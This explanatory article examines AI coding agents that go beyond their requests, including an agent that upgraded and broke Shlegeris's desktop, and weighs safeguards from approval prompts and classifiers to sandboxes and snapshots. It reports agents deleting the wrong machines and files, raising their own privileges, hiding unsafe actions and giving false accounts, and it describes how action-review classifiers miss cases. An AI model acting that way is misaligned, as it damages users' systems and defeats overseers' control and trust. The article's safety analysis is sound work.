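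OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did things that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to more often than GPT-5.5 did, although OpenAI said the absolute rates were low. In the test, both models continued partly finished coding sessions from OpenAI's internal use with simulated tools, and an automated monitor graded the results. In one internal case, a user had authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines. The model could not find them and ran its destructive cleanup on three others. OpenAI attributed such behaviour partly to the model treating anything not explicitly forbidden as allowed. It also found that system prompts emphasising persistence could make the problem worse, which fits the suspicion that Shlegeris's "just continue" instruction contributed to his agent's behaviour.

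### What the studies measured

A handful of cases can't show how agents usually fail. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 were incidents with confirmed harm, and the rest were demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label the whole set and reviewed its output.

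They found that the model contributed to 168 of the reports, the wrapper to 218 and the user's review of the agent's actions to 105, with many reports counted more than once. In 50 reports, the model understood the task but expanded it, which is the category closest to Shlegeris's case. One agent, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code. In another 28 reports, the user's instructions had dropped out of the context window during a long session. The Slashdot reader's guess about the context window was probably wrong for the 2024 run, but it described a real fault.

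In reports that recorded the agent's reaction to the harm, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, apologised in 21% and gave a false account in 11%. Shlegeris's agent carried on at first and apologised only once it could no longer connect. These percentages describe complaints people posted. People don't post about runs in which an agent finished and stopped, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how likely the next run is to go wrong.

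Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) ran controlled tests in *Agent Meltdowns*. They gave agents simple requests, such as summarising a file or analysing data at a web address, and put a harmless obstacle in the way, such as a missing file or a website error. Across four wrappers and eight models, 1,244 of 1,920 runs with an obstacle (64.8%) included at least one unsafe action of medium or high severity. The agents reported only half of these actions to the user. Language models graded the results, and in a check of 260 cases they agreed with human experts on the type of behaviour 96.5% of the time.

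Two of the scenarios involved protected files, and in at least one of them `sudo` needed no password, as on Shlegeris's desktop. In 144 such runs with GPT-5, Jha and colleagues counted 66 cases of an agent raising its own privileges. The user had asked about the file but had not said the agent could use administrator powers to read it.

This matches the failed network scans and the GRUB edit in the 2024 run, but not the upgrade, which Shlegeris's agent began without being blocked. An agent that behaves badly when blocked may need different treatment from one that keeps going after it has succeeded. The 64.8% rate comes from runs in which the researchers had deliberately broken something, so it shouldn't be applied to ordinary use.

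*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR scores each case for overreach and for deception on separate four-tier scales, which run from staying within the task, through subverting routine security or monitoring, to resisting people who are actively investigating the agent or trying to shut it down. Twenty-five of the incidents combined overreach with deception, but no agent effectively disabled monitors or erased the evidence from its logs.

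Shlegeris's agent would not fit this list well. It went well beyond the request, but there is no sign in its log that it knew he would object, and it described what it was doing as it worked. METR's sources are also narrow. Of the incidents, 18 came from its own tests, 21 from Anthropic's published safety reports, three from an OpenAI blog post and two from companies that shared them anonymously. A company that publishes its failures will look worse in such a collection than one that doesn't. METR warns that it relies mostly on public reporting and so can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

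### Stopping when the request is met

The safeguard that would have taken effect earliest in the 2024 run was a system prompt that did not require a command in every message. With that prompt, the agent could have given Shlegeris the address and stopped just after logging in and checking that it was on the right machine.

For a request like this one, stopping at the first success would have had almost no downside. It is riskier in open-ended work, where an agent may fix one bug and leave a related one. Kudish's experience also suggests that a model may not use a proper way to finish even when a commercial wrapper provides one.

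A limit on the number of steps doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Jha and colleagues found that obstacles made runs two to three times as long as normal, and that runs with unsafe actions were longer still. They suggest stopping an agent when it exceeds a step limit set for its task, though they accept that this would also stop some agents that were recovering sensibly. The limit would have been hard to choose in Shlegeris's case, because the upgrade followed so soon after the search for the desktop that a limit low enough to prevent the upgrade could easily have ended the search first.

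### Approval before system changes

If the wrapper had required approval for system changes, the agent would have paused at the upgrade command, and Shlegeris would have come back after ten minutes to a working desktop and a request to approve the upgrade. He would probably have refused, or at least noticed that the agent had moved on to another task. It is less certain that he would have refused the later steps, because he saw the GRUB edit and let the agent continue.

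Approving an agent's actions requires someone to be present. When Claude Code asked about every command and file change by default, Anthropic acknowledged in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". Shlegeris had walked away after giving his agent a small task.

People also stop reading permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own projects and had less to lose, but that doesn't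 easily explain the decline over a session. Zhong and colleagues found the same problem in the field. In 80 of their reports, users had let the agent's actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt had given them too little information to judge.

Claude Code therefore now asks for approval much less often. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator has chosen another mode. A separate model, the classifier, checks actions before they run and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude then tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to its testers.

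According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier doesn't review file reads or edits to files inside the project. For most other actions, it receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Under that rule, it should block an upgrade like the one Shlegeris's agent ran, since he had asked only for a login.

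But Shlegeris had also told his agent that it needn't ask before installing software, and the classifier tends to misread this kind of instruction. In a test on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, it failed to block 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated an earlier remark as consent for an action the remark didn't cover. Anthropic called the classifier "arguably a regression" for anyone who was carefully reviewing every command, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

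In the August figures, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, against 3% of individual permission requests. They seem to give more attention to one question about a whole plan than to the fortieth question about a command. A plan to log in and then upgrade the operating system would have been easy to reject.

OpenAI made a similar change in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that approves or denies the first agent's requests to leave its sandbox. Codex users previously had to choose between frequent approval requests and giving the agent full access. The July deletions most commonly occurred when users had left automatic review off, which shows the weakness of making it optional.

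### An account without root rights

With an ordinary account on the desktop, the agent could have logged in and looked around, but the upgrade, the restart command and the GRUB edit would all have failed. This would have been the simplest single safeguard that prevented the damage and still let the agent carry out the original request.

Shlegeris's argument for wide access applies to other jobs, such as installing system packages. The owner can keep a second account for that work and give the agent access to it only when needed, which is a small nuisance. Remembering to remove the access afterward is harder. PocketOS had a similar problem. Crane said the token had been created for managing web domains, but it could also delete storage volumes.

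Removing an agent's root rights protects system files better than it protects the owner's files. An agent running under the owner's account can delete their documents without `sudo`, so this safeguard would not have saved Shumer's home directory. Among the incidents and attacks that Zhong and colleagues analysed, 15% harmed system files and 14% harmed the user's own files outside the project. Most of the remaining damage was inside the project, where the agent needs write permission to do its work.

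### A disposable machine

Developers often run agents in a virtual machine or container that they can delete afterwards. Shlegeris's agent could have practised upgrading Ubuntu in one, but this would have done little for his actual request, which was for access to his real desktop. An agent in a container on the laptop would still have needed the network and a working SSH key to log in to the desktop, and with both it could have upgraded the desktop just as before.

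Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because each new capability must be configured and any task that requires the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which the sandbox didn't suit the work. Some sandboxes blocked tests and builds, while in others the agent could damage the project files it had been given. They note that users tend to turn the sandbox off when a wrapper keeps offering to rerun a failed command outside it.

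The evidence that limits help is better for mistakes on the agent's own machine. A sandbox that excluded the home directory would have stopped the deletion that Sottiaux described. The PocketOS incident shows the limit of such isolation, because the agent was already working in a test environment but could reach a credential that gave it access to the live one.

### Snapshots and backups

If Shlegeris's desktop had saved a snapshot of its disk before the upgrade, he could have restored the earlier system instead of diagnosing the fault, though the agent would still have taken the same actions and the machine would still have failed to start. The snapshot would have had to include the kernels and GRUB's configuration, which some installations keep on a separate partition, and he would still have had to be at the desktop to restore it.

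Snapshots take up disk space and some time to set up, but they don't restrict what the agent can do, so they are the easiest of these safeguards to combine with wide access. They can't undo some kinds of harm, such as a leaked password. Where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether people recovered from the harm, 31% of cases were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort and 40% involved some permanent loss.

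A backup also has to be somewhere the agent can't delete it. Railway kept PocketOS's volume backups with the volume, so one command deleted both. Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reports that PocketOS first had to fall back on a three-month-old copy, and that Railway later restored the lost data from disaster backups held elsewhere.

Zhong and colleagues tested a more ambitious version, a filesystem called YoloFS. It sets aside an agent's file changes until the user accepts them, and it shows the agent which files changed after each command. They gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. The agent caught the problem in one task without YoloFS, but with it the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the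 other three. On 112 routine tasks, the success rate was about the same with and without YoloFS (99% and 98%), while the average number of interruptions per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4.

The projects in the damage test had at most 41 lines of code, which made odd changes easy to spot. The three tasks in which the agent missed the damage are more relevant here, because each time it saw the changes and judged them a normal part of the job, much as Shlegeris's agent judged its upgrade safe. YoloFS also covers only the computer it runs on, so on Shlegeris's laptop it would not have held back any changes to the desktop.
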